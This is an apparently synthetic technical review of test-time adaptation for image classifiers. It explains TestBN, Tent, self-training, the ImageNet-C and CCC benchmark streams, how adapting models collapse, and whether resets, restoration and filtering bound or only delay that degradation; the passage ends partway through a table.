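# Resets, weight restoration and sample filtering as safeguards against collapse in test-time adaptation

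## Test-time adaptation and the streams it is tested on

Test-time adaptation (TTA) is a group of machine-learning methods that update a trained model's weights while it is in use, with only unlabelled inputs to learn from. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that output a probability for each possible class. The model as deployed is the source model, and its weights are the source weights. The batches of unlabelled inputs that arrive after deployment form a stream. Conditions may change over the stream, such as when day turns to night or fog comes in.

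Over a short stream, test-time adaptation often recovers much of the accuracy lost when conditions change. Over a long stream, it can make the model less accurate than the unadapted source model, or reduce its predictions to a few classes, because every update relies on unverified predictions. Researchers have proposed a range of safeguards, and the main question about each is whether it limits the damage or only delays it.

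*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes TTA under test-time learning, which covers methods that change a model's state using signals from deployment. It distinguishes this from test-time scaling, where a system uses more computation on an answer and typically keeps no lasting change. Different TTA methods update normalisation layers, prompts, small add-on adapters, the input itself, or all the weights.

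### Why changed inputs break a classifier

Test-time adaptation is usually tested on ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) reports that the network classifies 76.1 per cent of clean test photographs correctly. Fog, blur, sensor noise and similar corruptions cut its accuracy to 39.2 per cent on average, and to 18.0 per cent at their strongest.

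Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, traced much of this loss to one component, the batch-normalisation layer. Each layer of the network produces a set of channels, and the numbers in a channel (its activations) measure how strongly some pattern appears in the image. Batch normalisation puts every channel on a common scale before the next layer processes it. For an activation x the output is

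y = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ (the scale) and β (the shift) are weights that the network learned in training. During training the layer computes μ and σ from each batch. In ordinary use it applies fixed values that summarise the whole training set.

Those fixed values no longer match the data when the inputs change. Suppose a channel had mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, and fog lowers these to 0.5 and 0.25. Normalising with the stored values then gives the channel a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, whereas the later layers were trained on inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mismatch carries through the network to the class probabilities.

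### TestBN, the baseline that learns nothing

The simplest repair is to compute μ and σ afresh from the test images and leave every weight alone. When Schneider and colleagues did this with all the images of one corruption, ResNet-50's average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 39.2 to 50.7 per cent. With only eight images at a time it still reached 48.6 per cent. For such small batches they blended the new statistics with the stored ones, counting the stored ones as if they came from N extra images:

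μ̄ = N/(N+n) · μ(source) + n/(N+n) · μ(test)

Here n is the number of test images, and the same blend applies to the variance. With N set to 16, even a single test image helped. The gain nearly vanished, however, for larger networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

This procedure is test-batch normalisation, or TestBN. In its plain form it carries nothing from one batch to the next, so a bad batch cannot affect later ones. This makes it a useful second baseline alongside the source model, because if an adapting method scores below TestBN, its learning has hurt performance.

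TestBN can score below the source model. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) identifies three conditions that distort the batch statistics: a mixture of corruptions in one batch, very small batches, and batches in which some classes dominate. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) reports results on DomainNet-126, where a model trained on real-world images is tested on images from other domains. The source model scored 54.7 per cent, while TestBN scored 54.4 per cent with batches of 64 and 49.6 per cent with batches of 10. Many newer networks, including vision transformers, have no batch-normalisation layers, so TestBN cannot be used on them.

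### Entropy and Tent

Most TTA methods go further and learn from the test images. Without labels they need some other quantity to improve, and the most common choice is entropy, a measure of how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. For probabilities p₁, p₂, … it is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

A classifier with three classes, cat, dog and fox, might give a picture the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The terms −p ln p are then 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322, so the entropy H is 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three equal probabilities. If an update changes the prediction to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the terms become 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230, and H falls to 0.80. A prediction of 1, 0 and 0 would have an entropy of zero.

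This sum does not include the true label. If the picture showed a dog, the update lowered the entropy but moved the prediction further from the truth. Entropy minimisation therefore depends on confident predictions being right more often than less confident ones. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Tent* on CIFAR-100-C, a set of small corrupted images in 100 classes. Predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates, and heavier corruption raised entropy.

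Their method, Tent (short for "test entropy"), is the starting point for most of the field. It works as follows.

1. Before the stream begins, Tent discards the stored μ and σ of every normalisation layer. It marks the scales γ and shifts β as adjustable and freezes everything else. The adjustable weights make up less than 1 per cent of the total.
2. When a batch arrives, each normalisation layer computes μ and σ from that batch, as in TestBN, and the network issues its predictions.
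3. Tent computes the entropy of those predictions and works out, by backpropagation, how a small change in each γ and β would alter it.
4. It moves every γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy. On ImageNet the batch size was 64 and the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, was 0.00025.
5. The new γ and β stay in place for the next batch. The current batch already has its predictions, so the update can only help or hurt later ones.

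Tent differs from TestBN at step 5, because it carries its updates from one batch to the next for as long as data arrive. It also matters that Tent works on whole batches. For a single image, the easiest way to lower entropy is to put all the probability on the class that is already most likely. Wang, Shelhamer and their co-authors relied on the shared γ and β to prevent this, since the same values have to serve every image in the batch.

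On ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet, Tent reduced the error to 44.0 per cent, against 49.9 per cent for TestBN and 50.2 per cent for the best earlier method that changed the training instead. The Tent paper also reports a failure. When a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographs of house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3 to 79.8 per cent.

### Self-training

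The other large family of methods is self-training, in which the model adapts on pseudo-labels, which are predictions used as if they were true labels. The older form keeps only predictions above a confidence threshold and trains the model on the most probable class for each. In the Tent experiments on CIFAR-10-C, this cut the error from 40.8 per cent for the source model to 15.7 per cent, compared with 17.3 per cent for TestBN and 14.3 per cent for Tent.

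A softer form uses the whole set of probabilities as the target. If q is the target and p the model's prediction, the loss is −(q₁ log p₁ + q₂ log p₂ + …), which is smallest when p matches q. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) point out in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* that Tent is a special case in which the model's own prediction replaces q, so the loss becomes the entropy. Their method, CoTTA, takes q from a second copy of the network, called the teacher, and uses it to train the first copy, called the student.

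The same paper moved the field towards changing streams. Earlier work had mostly adapted to one fixed condition at a time, but conditions may change quickly. For example, a car's camera may become overexposed within a second as the car leaves a tunnel. In the continual setting, the model starts from the source weights only once and must predict and update on each batch as it arrives.

### The test streams

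Nearly all the streams derive from ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich made it by applying 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation photographs, each at five levels of severity, for 75 versions in all. The types fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital) and imitate faults that occur in real photography. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and frost forms on lenses. In the early TTA papers, models adapted to each version separately and returned to the source weights in between, so the results cover only short stretches of adaptation.

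Concatenated ImageNet-C (CIN-C) joins the 15 corruptions end to end at the highest severity, with 50,000 images of each and 750,000 in total. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) criticised this stream as too short to show where a slowly declining method will settle. They also noted that its difficulty varies a great deal from one corruption to the next, which makes trends hard to see, and that every change is abrupt.

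Their replacement is Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), which applies two corruptions to every image, one on top of the other. To control difficulty, they first applied pairs of corruptions to the same 5,000 photographs, at all severities from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25, and measured an unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy on each combination. This took more than 463 million images. Each run begins with one corruption alone, at a severity where the ResNet-50's accuracy is near a chosen target. At each step, either the first corruption weakens or the second strengthens, along the path that keeps average accuracy closest to the target, until the first is gone. A third corruption then starts to replace the second, and so on.

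The targets are about 34, 17 and 2 per cent for CCC-Easy, CCC-Medium and CCC-Hard. Each difficulty has nine runs, combining three speeds (1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images per step) with three orderings of the corruptions. A run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as CIN-C, or about 117,000 updates with batches of 64. On CCC-Medium, the transition from one corruption to the next takes 34 steps on average, or about 68,000 images at the middle speed. Each underlying photograph recurs about 150 times, but with new crops, flips and corruptions.

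Recurring streams repeat the same conditions in the same order. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, give the example of a surveillance camera that meets the same changes of light every day. Their tests run through the sequence 20 times. Sójka and colleagues also use 20 passes, and 100 in one experiment. Because the conditions repeat, a drop in accuracy on fog between the first and twentieth passes cannot be due to harder images. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, make a harsher version from only the four corruptions on which the source model scores under 10 per cent.

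The table shows the average accuracy (%) of the source model, TestBN and Tent over whole streams, with a batch size of 64. The figures for CIN-C and the first three CCC rows come from Press and colleagues, and the rest from Sójka and colleagues.

| Stream | Source model | TestBN | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIN-C | 18.0 | 31.5 | 15.6 |
| CCC-Easy | 34.1 | 42.6 | 3.9 |
| CCC-Medium | 17.3 | 27.9 | 1.4 |
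| CCC-Hard | 1.5 | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| CCC-Medium, one run (2026) | 16.8 | 27.3 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet-C sequence, 20 passes (2026) | 18.0 | 31.4 | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C sequence, 20 passes (2026) | 56.5 | 79.1 | 20.1 |

The two groups' results on CCC-Medium, obtained three years apart, agree closely. Results on CCC-Hard need some care to interpret, because the source model classifies only about one in 70 images correctly, so it is a very weak baseline.

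CIFAR-10-C is a less dependable test. Press and colleagues ran Tent on an endless version of it and saw no collapse after 100 million images. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) also reports no collapse on a long CIFAR-10-C stream for either Tent or the filtering method EATA. Yet Tent ended far below the source model in the 20 passes above. Stability on this dataset evidently depends on the set-up, and a good result on it is weak evidence of stability on a stream with 1,000 classes.

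### The safeguards

Five kinds of safeguard protect against such losses. Resets set the weights back to their source values in one step, either at fixed intervals or when a warning sign appears. Restoration moves the weights back towards those values gradually or a few at a time. Weight-averaged teachers, whose weights are a slow running average of the student's past weights, supply the training targets. Sample filtering excludes inputs with unreliable predictions, usually those with high entropy, from the update. Sharpness-aware updates move the weights to regions where small weight changes barely alter the entropy, so that one bad gradient does less harm. Many methods combine several of these. For example, SAR, by Niu, Wu and their co-authors, filters samples, makes sharpness-aware updates and resets the weights if needed.

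## How an adapting model collapses

Researchers use "collapse" for two different failures. Press and colleagues apply it to any adapting model whose accuracy falls below that of the source model. Most other groups mean that the model's predictions concentrate on a few classes whatever the input. Hoang and colleagues define this second failure formally, saying that a model has collapsed if some set of classes still occurs in the stream while the probability that the model predicts any of them goes to zero. From here on, "collapse" means that predictions concentrate in this way, and a model that has only lost too much accuracy is "below the source model".

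### Telling the two failures apart

Falling below the source model's accuracy and predicting only a few classes often happen together, but each can occur without the other. With a vision transformer on CCC-Medium, Press and colleagues measured 42.0 per cent accuracy for the source model and 38.5 per cent for EATA, a method that filters samples and penalises drift. A model that predicts only m of 1,000 equally common classes can classify at most m in every 1,000 images correctly, so 38.5 per cent accuracy requires predicting at least 385 classes. EATA therefore cannot have predicted only a handful of classes throughout the stream, though it could have collapsed late, because the score is an average over 7.5 million images.

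A collapsed model can score higher than its source model if the source model is very weak. On CCC-Hard, the source model scores 1.5 per cent, while a model that had collapsed to 20 classes could still reach 2 per cent, so comparing the two accuracies would not reveal the collapse.

The choice of definition also changes which published methods count as collapsed. Hoang and colleagues ran 20 passes over CIFAR-10-C with correlated labels, meaning that neighbouring images tend to share a class. The source model had an error of 43.5 per cent, while the adaptation method ROID had an error of 72.7 per cent on both the first and last passes. Hoang and colleagues call ROID stable because its error does not grow, but by the definition in *RDumb* it had collapsed from the start. They also call a second method, MECTA, stable, although its error rose from 72.2 to 88.8 per cent. That description is doubtful,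 because a model that gives every image the same label would have an error of 90 per cent.

Concentrated predictions can be correct. Niu and colleagues built a stream in which the ImageNet-C images arrive sorted by class, so a perfect classifier would put a whole batch into one or two classes, just as a collapsed one would. Lim and colleagues point out that nobody can tell these cases apart during use, because the true labels are missing. In the laboratory, researchers can compare predictions with the labels. Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, count a model as collapsed when it assigns more than half of the stream to one class, and they plot the share of its most-predicted class beside that of the most common true class. A deployed system needs a substitute for the labels, such as a test on stored images. The method in *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) regularly re-classifies a bank of samples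 with the current model and records the largest share assigned to any one class. If the bank covers many classes, a run of similar images in the stream should disturb this measure less.

### Why an entropy step favours the leading class

A classifier's last layer gives every class a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Kang and Guo work out how one step of entropy minimisation changes these scores. For a class k with logit z_k and probability p_k, the step moves the logit in proportion to

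−∂H/∂z_k = p_k · (log p_k + H)

where H is the entropy of the prediction. A logit therefore rises only if the probability of its class is above exp(−H). Unless all the probabilities are equal, the leading class always meets this condition. Its logit also rises by more than any other, so its lead over every other class widens.

The earlier prediction of 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for fox has an entropy of 1.03, and exp(−1.03) is 0.36. Only cat has a probability above that. The formula gives +0.168 for cat, −0.052 for dog and −0.116 for fox. After a step of size 1 on the logits, the probabilities are 0.56, 0.27 and 0.17.

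Tent changes the logits only through γ and β, which all images share, so the rest of the batch can change an image's predicted class. This lets Tent correct mistakes, but it also lets mistakes spread from one image to others. When the images in a batch lean towards different classes, their effects on γ and β partly cancel, but if they all lean towards the same class, nothing in the batch opposes the drift towards it.

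Kang and Guo prove a bound for that case. Suppose every image in a batch has the same leading class, let L be the average entropy of the batch (the loss that Tent minimises), and let p̄ be the average probability of the leading class. Then

p̄ ≥ exp(−L)

No probability in a prediction exceeds the largest one, so the entropy H is at least −log of the largest probability, and the largest probability is at least exp(−H). Because the exponential curve is convex, the inequality also holds for averages over the batch. When the average entropy L is 1.03, the largest probability must average at least 36 per cent, and when L is 0.1, at least 90 per cent. As L approaches zero, which is the goal of entropy minimisation, this average must approach 100 per cent.

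The bound starts from a strong premise, since all the images already rank the same class first. It describes how a shared leaning hardens into certainty. To explain where the leaning comes from, Kang and Guo turn to vision-language models such as CLIP, which describe each image by a feature vector and choose the class whose name has the most similar text vector. Corruption makes the feature vectors of different images more alike. Suppose that all the vectors in a batch lie within a distance ε of one direction, and that one class leads every other along that direction by a margin ρ greater than 2ε. The average probability of that class is then at least

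1 − (K − 1) · exp(−(ρ − 2ε)/τ)

where K is the number of classes and τ is a small constant that sharpens the probabilities. With ten classes and (ρ − 2ε)/τ equal to 5, this comes to 94 per cent before any adaptation.

Their measurements fit this account. Strong Gaussian noise raised the average similarity between CLIP's image features from 0.79 to 0.92, where 1 means identical directions. Tent collapsed on six of the seven vision-language models tested on CIFAR-10-C. On the corruptions where it collapsed, it assigned on average between 61 and 96 per cent of the stream to one class, although each class made up 10 per cent of the images. For the standard CLIP model, accuracy on those corruptions fell from 43.7 to 23.1 per cent. Adding a loss term that keeps the batch's average prediction near an estimate of the true class distribution cut the largest class share to 12.6 per cent and raised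 accuracy to 70.2 per cent. Accuracy recovered when the bias was removed, which is better evidence that the bias causes the accuracy loss than the correlation alone. The proof that corruption creates the bias covers only vision-language models, but *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) also reports that biased predictions lead to collapse in ordinary classifiers, on hospital tissue images as well as ImageNet.

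### A model that follows the noise

Entropy minimisation can also ruin accuracy while the model still predicts every class. Press and colleagues give an example with two classes of points in a plane. The clean classes are centred on (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with a variance of 1 along the line that joins them and 0.03 across it. To corrupt the data, they rotate the points by 20 degrees and add noise. The noise has a variance of 0.25 in one direction and a much larger variance in a direction nearly at right angles to the difference between the classes. The model is a batch-normalisation layer followed by a linear classifier, and Tent adapts only the two scales γ, taking 60,000 steps on 300,000 points.

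Two runs differ only in the larger noise variance. When it is 4, accuracy rises and stays high. When it is 25, accuracy rises at first, but the weights then move past the good setting to one with low entropy and low accuracy.

The difference arises because a prediction is more confident when the point lies farther from the decision boundary. The class centres are only 2 apart, whereas noise with a variance of 25 typically displaces a point by about 5. A classifier that gives more weight to the noisy direction therefore puts more points far from its boundary and reaches a lower entropy, although that direction carries almost no information about the class. The points lie symmetrically around the centre and the classifier has no offset, so half of them still land on each side. The classifier loses accuracy but does not collapse in the sense of predicting fewer classes.

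The example also predicts that the adapted weights keep growing, because larger weights push every point further from the boundary. Press and colleagues confirmed this growth in all layers of a ResNet-50 that adapted to CCC-Medium with EATA's filtered loss but without its penalty on drift. However, the growth became visible only after accuracy had collapsed. They conclude that penalizing the size of the weights is not enough to prevent the failure. The result also suggests that weight growth is a poor early warning, at least in this set-up.

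Full-sized networks also gain accuracy and then lose it. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) ran Tent for 50,000 steps on a ResNet-50 and tracked its embeddings, the feature vectors passed to its last layer. In more than 98 per cent of cases, the embeddings of the test images formed tighter clusters throughout. At first these clusters stayed near the average embeddings of the training classes, and accuracy rose. Later they moved away, and accuracy fell as the distance grew, with a correlation of −0.79 between the two changes. The number of steps before accuracy began to fall varied with the data. Because the clusters tighten in both phases, a model's growing confidence does not show which phase it is in.

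### How wrong pseudo-labels merge two classes

Self-training on pseudo-labels can collapse without any entropy loss. Hoang and colleagues analyse this with a very small model. Each input is a single number, drawn from one of two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with means μ₀ and μ₁. The model keeps its own estimate of each class's mean and variance, and gives each input the class under which it is more likely. It starts with the correct values. At every step it labels the new points and then moves each class mean towards the points that have just received that label:

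new mean = (1 − α) · old mean + α · average of the points with that label

The update rate α plays the same role as in a weight-averaged teacher. Hoang and colleagues simulate a difficult stream by manually changing some correct class-1 labels to class 0. The share of points labelled 0 at step t that truly belong to class 1 is ε_t.

Their first theorem follows the distance d_t between the model's mean for class 0 and the true mean of class 1. This distance starts at |μ₀ − μ₁| and shrinks as class 0 absorbs points from class 1. If p₀ is the proportion of class 0 in the stream, then

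d_t − d_(t−1) ≤ α · p₀ · ( |μ₀ − μ₁| − d_(t−1) / (1 − ε_t) )

Whenever the bracket is negative, the distance must shrink. Rearranging this gives the condition in their corollary: the model collapses if, over a long enough run of steps,

ε_t > 1 − d_(t−1) / |μ₀ − μ₁|

while ε_t stays at or below p₁, the proportion of class 1.

Their simulation used means of 0 and 2, equally common classes and α = 0.05. At the start d is 2 and the threshold on the right is zero, so any error moves the mean. An error share of 10 per cent shrinks d by at least 0.0056 in the first step. Once d has fallen to 1.8, the threshold is 10 per cent, so the same error share no longer guarantees that d shrinks. The collapse continues only if errors increase, and they do because the boundary between the classes moves with the mean of class 0, putting more points from class 1 on the wrong side. Sójka and colleagues describe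 the same loop in networks with a teacher, where a degraded teacher supplies worse pseudo-labels for the next batch.

The process ends when the model labels every point 0. Half of those points belong to class 1, so the error share is 0.5, and d has fallen to 1, where the threshold is also 0.5. For these values, a lemma in the same paper shows that class 0 ends as a single cluster with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2 that covers all the data. The simulation released 6,000 points in batches of 10 and flipped 10 per cent of the correct class-1 labels at every step, and the two clusters merged as predicted. Without the flips, the same model stayed accurate and settled on the true distribution.

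Hoang and colleagues attribute collapse to both the stream and the algorithm. The stream determines the class proportions and the distance between classes, while the algorithm determines the update rate α and influences the error share ε_t. In the theorem, α and p₀ are outside the bracket, so a lower update rate slows the collapse but does not change the condition for it.

The theory covers one dimension, two classes and fixed class proportions, with artificially added errors, but its prediction about similar classes held in a real network. Hoang and colleagues ran RoTTA, a teacher-student method, over the 20 correlated passes of CIFAR-10-C. RoTTA's error was 24.6 per cent on the first pass, exceeded the source model's on the seventh and reached 70.3 per cent on the last. By then it labelled almost every animal as a deer and vehicles as airplanes. The classes that merged tended to have similar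 features in the source model, which corresponds to a small distance |μ₀ − μ₁| in the theory.

### Gradient spikes and shortcuts

Niu and colleagues measured the gradients of a ResNet-50 while Tent adapted it to images with Gaussian noise. The network used group normalisation, which computes μ and σ within each image instead of across a batch. At severity 3 the network adapted well and the size of the gradient stayed in a steady range. At severity 5 the gradient suddenly grew as the predictions began to move to a single class, then dropped to almost zero. From this they infer that a few test images with very large gradients push the network into collapse.

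The timing of the gradient spike doesn't show whether it is a cause or a symptom of collapse. The SAR paper's tests of gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, give some support to the view that it is a cause. On a vision transformer with strong shot noise, a low cap prevented collapse, but the network then gained little over the source model. With a higher cap, the network was free to adapt, and it collapsed. SAR's filtering and sharpness-aware updates are based on this diagnosis.

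In *ZeroSiam*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) identify two shortcuts in a model's outputs that lower entropy without improving classification. The first is to inflate the logits. Doubling them in the cat, dog and fox example changes the probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, which lowers the entropy from 1.03 to 0.85 but leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged. The second is to align the outputs of all images with one dominant class. The paper measures this alignment by dividing the length of the average logit vector by the length of the individual vectors, a ratio that nears 1 when all the outputs point the same way. On images with heavy snow, both the logits and this ratio grew under Tent while accuracy collapsed.

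Any fully confident prediction has zero entropy, so a model that confidently gives every image the same class has the same low loss as one that confidently gives every image its correct class. Chen and colleagues argue that filtering cannot remove this problem, because the remaining images can still drive the model to predict the same class for every image.

The two shortcuts are more dangerous when the source model is often wrong. In *ZeroSiam*, Chen and colleagues let models adapt only on images that the source model had misclassified, one image at a time, and then tested them on the full set. Averaged over five networks and four groups of corruption, Tent's accuracy was 21.7 per cent, compared with 29.0 for the source model. In *The Entropy Enigma*, however, Press and colleagues also adapted only on misclassified images, and Tent still raised accuracy on held-out images by 10.5 points,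 compared with 12.4 points when it adapted on all the images. Their images had noise of medium severity, and the run lasted 1,000 steps. In the same *ZeroSiam* experiment, Tent raised the accuracy of the vision transformer ViT-Base from 28.4 to 42.9 per cent on blurred images but lowered it from 8.1 to 0.2 per cent on noisy ones. Wrong predictions evidently do not always ruin adaptation, but they do so readily when the source model's accuracy is low.

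### What speeds collapse up

Correlated labels, small batches and severe shifts each make the updates worse, partly by distorting normalisation and partly by strengthening the mechanisms above. The table shows Tent's average accuracy (%) on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, as Niu and colleagues measured it. The group-normalised ResNet-50 and the layer-normalised vision transformer both compute μ and σ within each image.

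| Network | Source model | Images sorted by class | One image per batch | 15 corruptions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 18.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 30.6 | 22.0 | 21.5 | 13.4 |
| ViT-Base, layer normalisation | 29.9 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 16.5 |

Correlated labels harm batch normalisation because the layer removes features that the images in a batch share, whether they come from the test conditions or the class. If every image shows a dog, the batch mean includes the features of dogs, and subtracting it removes evidence that later layers need. Entropy minimisation adds to the problem. The model correctly favours the same class for every image, so each update pushes it further towards that class, and the batch has no images of other classes to counteract this. The changes to γ and β remain when the next class arrives.

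Small batches distort the estimates of μ and σ, and they also constrain the shared weights less, because each update has to suit fewer images. Networks that normalise within each image avoid the faulty estimates, which explains most of the gap between the first row and the other two. The group-normalised ResNet-50 still ended below its source model in all three settings, so normalisation is not the only cause.

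Even with the vision transformer, the same method can greatly improve accuracy on some corruptions and fail on others, a difference that average accuracy obscures. On the sorted stream, accuracy rose from 29.1 to 54.4 per cent for defocus blur, but fell from 6.7 to 1.4 per cent for shot noise and from 15.8 to 7.7 per cent for snow.

Severe shifts cause more wrong predictions, which corresponds to a larger ε_t in the Gaussian analysis, and they also change the kind of error. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, found that as corruption became more severe, the features of misclassified images lay increasingly closer to the last-layer weights of the wrong class than to those of the right one. ("Neural collapse" here means a regular arrangement of features that emerges late in ordinary training, and is unrelated to the failures above.) An entropy step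 then reinforces an already firm error. In the mixed stream of Niu and colleagues, Tent raised the vision transformer's accuracy from 53.8 to 70.2 per cent at severity 3, but lowered it from 29.9 to 16.5 per cent at severity 5. Tent can also fail under milder corruption. In the same test, the group-normalised ResNet-50 dropped from 54.0 to 33.1 per cent at severity 3.

### Why further adaptation does not undo a collapse

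Once a model gives nearly all its probability to one class, the entropy loss has almost no gradient left. If three classes have probabilities 0.999, 0.0005 and 0.0005, the gradient on the leading class's logit has a magnitude of 0.0076, about 22 times smaller than the 0.168 in the cat, dog and fox example. This agrees with the near-zero gradients that Niu and colleagues saw after the spike. The remaining gradient also reinforces the collapse, because each entropy step widens the dominant class's lead.

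Pseudo-labels cannot reverse a collapse either, because a collapsed model never predicts the classes it has dropped and so never assigns their labels to any image. In the Gaussian model, a class that receives no points keeps its old mean, while the other class goes on fitting all the data.

Returning to easier or familiar conditions does not help a collapsed model, because its weights remain altered. Hoang and colleagues ran TRIBE, another self-training method, through 20 passes of the same ImageNet-C corruptions. Its error was 63.6 per cent on the first pass, compared with 82.0 for the source model. It reached 96.5 per cent on the twelfth pass and stayed between 99.4 and 99.9 per cent for the remaining eight. If a model does worse than its source but still predicts many classes, its gradients and pseudo-labels still vary from image to image, and later updates can change its course. Hoang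 and colleagues see resetting all the weights to their source values as the only remedy for a collapsed model.

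## Bounding degradation versus delaying it

Further adaptation does not undo a collapse, so a safeguard has to act before the model collapses. Papers often describe the result as stable, but that can mean four different things.

1. Drift bound: the weights never move further than a fixed distance from the source weights, however long the stream runs.
2. Limited failure time: the model spends at most a fixed share of the stream in failure, meaning that its error exceeds a stated level.
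3. Accuracy floor: accuracy never falls more than a stated amount below that of the source model on the same stream.
4. Delay: failure comes later than it would without the safeguard.

A drift bound, a limit on failure time and an accuracy floor must all hold for streams of any length. A method that only delays collapse still fails, for example after ten million images instead of one million. The three bounds also limit different things. A model that misclassifies every image during 5 per cent of a stream meets a 5 per cent limit on failure time but falls below any useful accuracy floor. A model whose logits have all doubled may be far from its source weights, but it ranks the classes as before and keeps its accuracy.

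### How far gradient steps can carry the weights

Plain gradient descent changes the weights θ at step t by −η · g_t, where η is the step size and g_t is the gradient. After T steps the total change is

θ_T − θ_0 = −η · (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_T)

A sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths. If no gradient is longer than G, the drift therefore satisfies

‖θ_T − θ_0‖ ≤ η · G · T

One CCC run has 7.5 million images, or about 117,188 steps with batches of 64. At a step size of 0.00025, the drift can reach 117,188 × 0.00025 × G, or 29.3 G. The same settings give 2.9 G on CIN-C, which is a tenth as long. This limit grows in proportion to the length of the stream, so it does not bound drift when the stream can be arbitrarily long.

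Actual drift is usually smaller because gradients from different batches partly cancel. If they all had length G but pointed in unrelated directions, the typical drift over a CCC run would be η · G · √T, or 0.086 G. Entropy gradients probably cancel less than that, since Press and colleagues saw weights grow steadily on CCC-Medium, which suggests that many steps share a direction.

The limit of 29.3 G assumes plain gradient steps, and momentum raises it. With momentum, each step follows a running sum of past gradients, which is multiplied by a constant factor at every step. If that factor is 0.9, the sum can be ten times as long as a single gradient, and the limit for a CCC run rises to 293 G. Wang and colleagues used momentum when they ran Tent on ImageNet, and *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), which extends SAR, sets the factor to 0.9 with the same step size and batch size. For smaller datasets,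 Tent uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight, so the formula does not apply.

G is also not known in advance. *Adapt in the Wild* reports that gradient lengths differ in scale across models and types of shift, which makes it hard to choose a general clipping threshold. Gradients also lengthen just before a collapse, when a limit on drift would matter most. Clipping every gradient to a length c would replace G with c, but the limit would still grow with T. A safeguard bounds drift only if it stops that growth. Resetting every 1,000 steps does this by holding the limit at 0.25 G for plain steps.

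### Why limited drift leaves accuracy open

A bound on drift does not guarantee a minimum accuracy unless we also know how much a given drift can reduce accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels a number positive if it exceeds a threshold, which is 0 in the source model, and adaptation can move the threshold by at most 0.2. If the two classes sit at −10 and +10, the move changes nothing. If they sit at −0.1 and +0.1, a threshold of 0.2 labels every input negative, and accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent when the classes are equally common.

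TestBN is an extreme case because it learns no weights and so does not drift. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (August 2026) compares it with the source model, Tent and a version of EATA on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, starting each from a fresh copy of the source model. TestBN raised accuracy by 12.2 points on average but fell below the source model in 7 of the 75 conditions. Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average and fell below the source model in 6.

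The accuracy losses came at low severity, mostly under changes in brightness, fog, contrast or defocus blur that left the source model at least 90 per cent accurate. Under the mildest change in brightness, TestBN lost 0.79 points and Tent lost 1.14. These losses are small, but error accumulation cannot explain TestBN's. TestBN recomputes μ and σ, which also affect the network's output, so a measure of drift that counts only learned weights misses this change.

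Larger failures occur on harder streams. Press and colleagues tested a method that returns to the source weights every 1,000 steps. On CCC-Hard, a Swin transformer with these resets scored 8.0 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent without adaptation. They also strengthened EATA's penalty on drift to try to rescue the vision transformer that had fallen below its source model on CCC-Medium. Its accuracy dropped from 38.5 per cent to 27.8 with one and a half times the usual penalty, and to 16.5 with double. They did not report distances from the source weights, and a very strong penalty can make updates overshoot when the step size is fixed, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of drift. It does suggest that a stronger penalty does not reliably set a floor on accuracy.

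### What an accuracy floor needs

A model that never adapts never does worse than the source model. It is harder to guarantee this while also gaining accuracy, and unlabelled inputs may not contain enough information to do both. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) constructs two deployments, A and B, that receive exactly the same mixture of three inputs. The table shows the labels that the source and adapted models assign, and how often the true label is 1.

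| Input | Share of stream | Source model's label | Adapted model's label | True label is 1 in A | True label is 1 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | 1 | 0 | 25% | 75% |
| Second | 25% | 0 | 1 | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Third | 30% | 0 | 0 | 18.75% | 6.25% |

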